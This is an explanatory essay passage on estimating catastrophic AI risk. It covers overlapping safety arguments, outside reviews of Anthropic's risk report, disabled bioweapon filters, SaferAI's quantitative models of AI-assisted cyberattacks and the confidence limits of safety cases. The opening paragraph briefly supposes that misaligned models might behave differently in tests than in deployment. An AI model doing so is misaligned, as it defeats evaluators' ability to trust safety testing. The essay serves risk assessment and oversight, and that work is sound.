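(0.15 / 0.85)² × (0.30 / 0.70)² ≈ 0.0057, or a probability of about 0.6%

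If all four arguments depend on the same assumption, for example that misaligned models behave differently from aligned ones in tests, the probability might stay near 15%. That is about 26 times as high, yet a reader could call either figure "very unlikely". Anthropic would have to state how far it thinks the arguments overlap if it gave a number, though this would not show which figure is right.

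Outside reviewers have found mistakes of a more ordinary kind. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report, from February. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and doubted that such surveys give well-calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

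A bigger error concerned biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block dangerous requests were inactive for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded its February self-assessment, which had assumed the filters were working. An estimate of one in a million based on the same assumption would have been just as wrong and would have sounded more certain.

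### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to quantify some of these risks. In December 2025 it published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model begins with a scenario, such as a type of criminal attacking a type of victim, and divides the attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Analysts then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack does.

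SaferAI got these estimates from experts, who judged how much an AI system with a given score on standard hacking tests would help at each step. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. SaferAI also had language models act as experts, which makes it easier to update the estimates when a new model appears. A computer draws values from the range of answers many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. SaferAI found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though the main reason differed between scenarios.

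The following invented figures for ransomware show how such a model works:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $144 million |

Suppose we are 90% confident that each of the four figures in the last column is within a factor of two of the true value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the expected loss is between $36 million and $576 million. If the experts share a bias, such as overrating AI, the errors multiply, and the range is $9 million to $2.3 billion. In either case, a regulator with a limit of $100 million could not tell whether the system complied.

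The model would still be useful. It shows that most of the increase comes from more frequent and more successful attacks, so a developer should work on those first. Insurers and police also keep records of ransomware, so within a few years somebody could compare the prediction with real losses. A similar model of a biological catastrophe would have to depend on expert judgment for much longer.

SaferAI's researchers contributed to the September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. It compares this approach, in which analysts estimate the risk of a scenario, with one that uses a network of linked probabilities to set thresholds. The paper treats basic questions about both as open, including how to structure the models, combine different kinds of evidence and check the results. It also argues that better mathematics will not be enough, because independent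 evaluators must also assess the systems, companies must disclose sensitive details to at least some outsiders, and an institution must keep the models up to date.

### How much confidence a safety case can support

A company that cannot calculate a risk directly may still argue that the risk is low, and a reviewer then has to decide how far to trust the argument. The system has to be "acceptably safe" in a given context, in the words of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). If nobody has defined that phrase, two reviewers can agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

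Even with a clear target, doubts about the argument limit what it can prove. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 that a very low risk estimate is often less certain than the number suggests, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Suppose that a safety case concludes that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. A reviewer is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be one in 100 if it were not. The reviewer's overall estimate is:

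0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or one in 10,000

This is 100 times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the company lowered its estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the reviewer's figure would hardly change. To bring that figure down to two in a million, the reviewer would have to be 99.99% sure that the argument is right.

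It is hard to be confident in a long safety argument, even when each claim in it is probably true. If a safety case depends on eight independent claims and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is only 66%. Developers can improve on this by adding separate safeguards, so that the system stays safe if one claim is false.

In 2025 a group led by Stephen Barrett tried to measure confidence in a safety case which argued that a frontier model was not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but the attempt exposed weaknesses they could then fix. They also proposed having several language models estimate confidence in each basic claim and revise their answers after seeing the others', which would make the process easier to repeat. But models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so agreement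 among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

Regulators could limit the claims they accept, as British regulators did with nuclear software. Suppose no reviewer can justify more than 99% confidence in an AI safety case, and the risk would be one in 100 if the case were wrong. Then no company should get credit for a risk below one in 10,000 (1% of one in 100) based on one argument, even if its own estimate is lower. To get credit for a lower risk, it would need a second safeguard whose success did not depend on the same argument.
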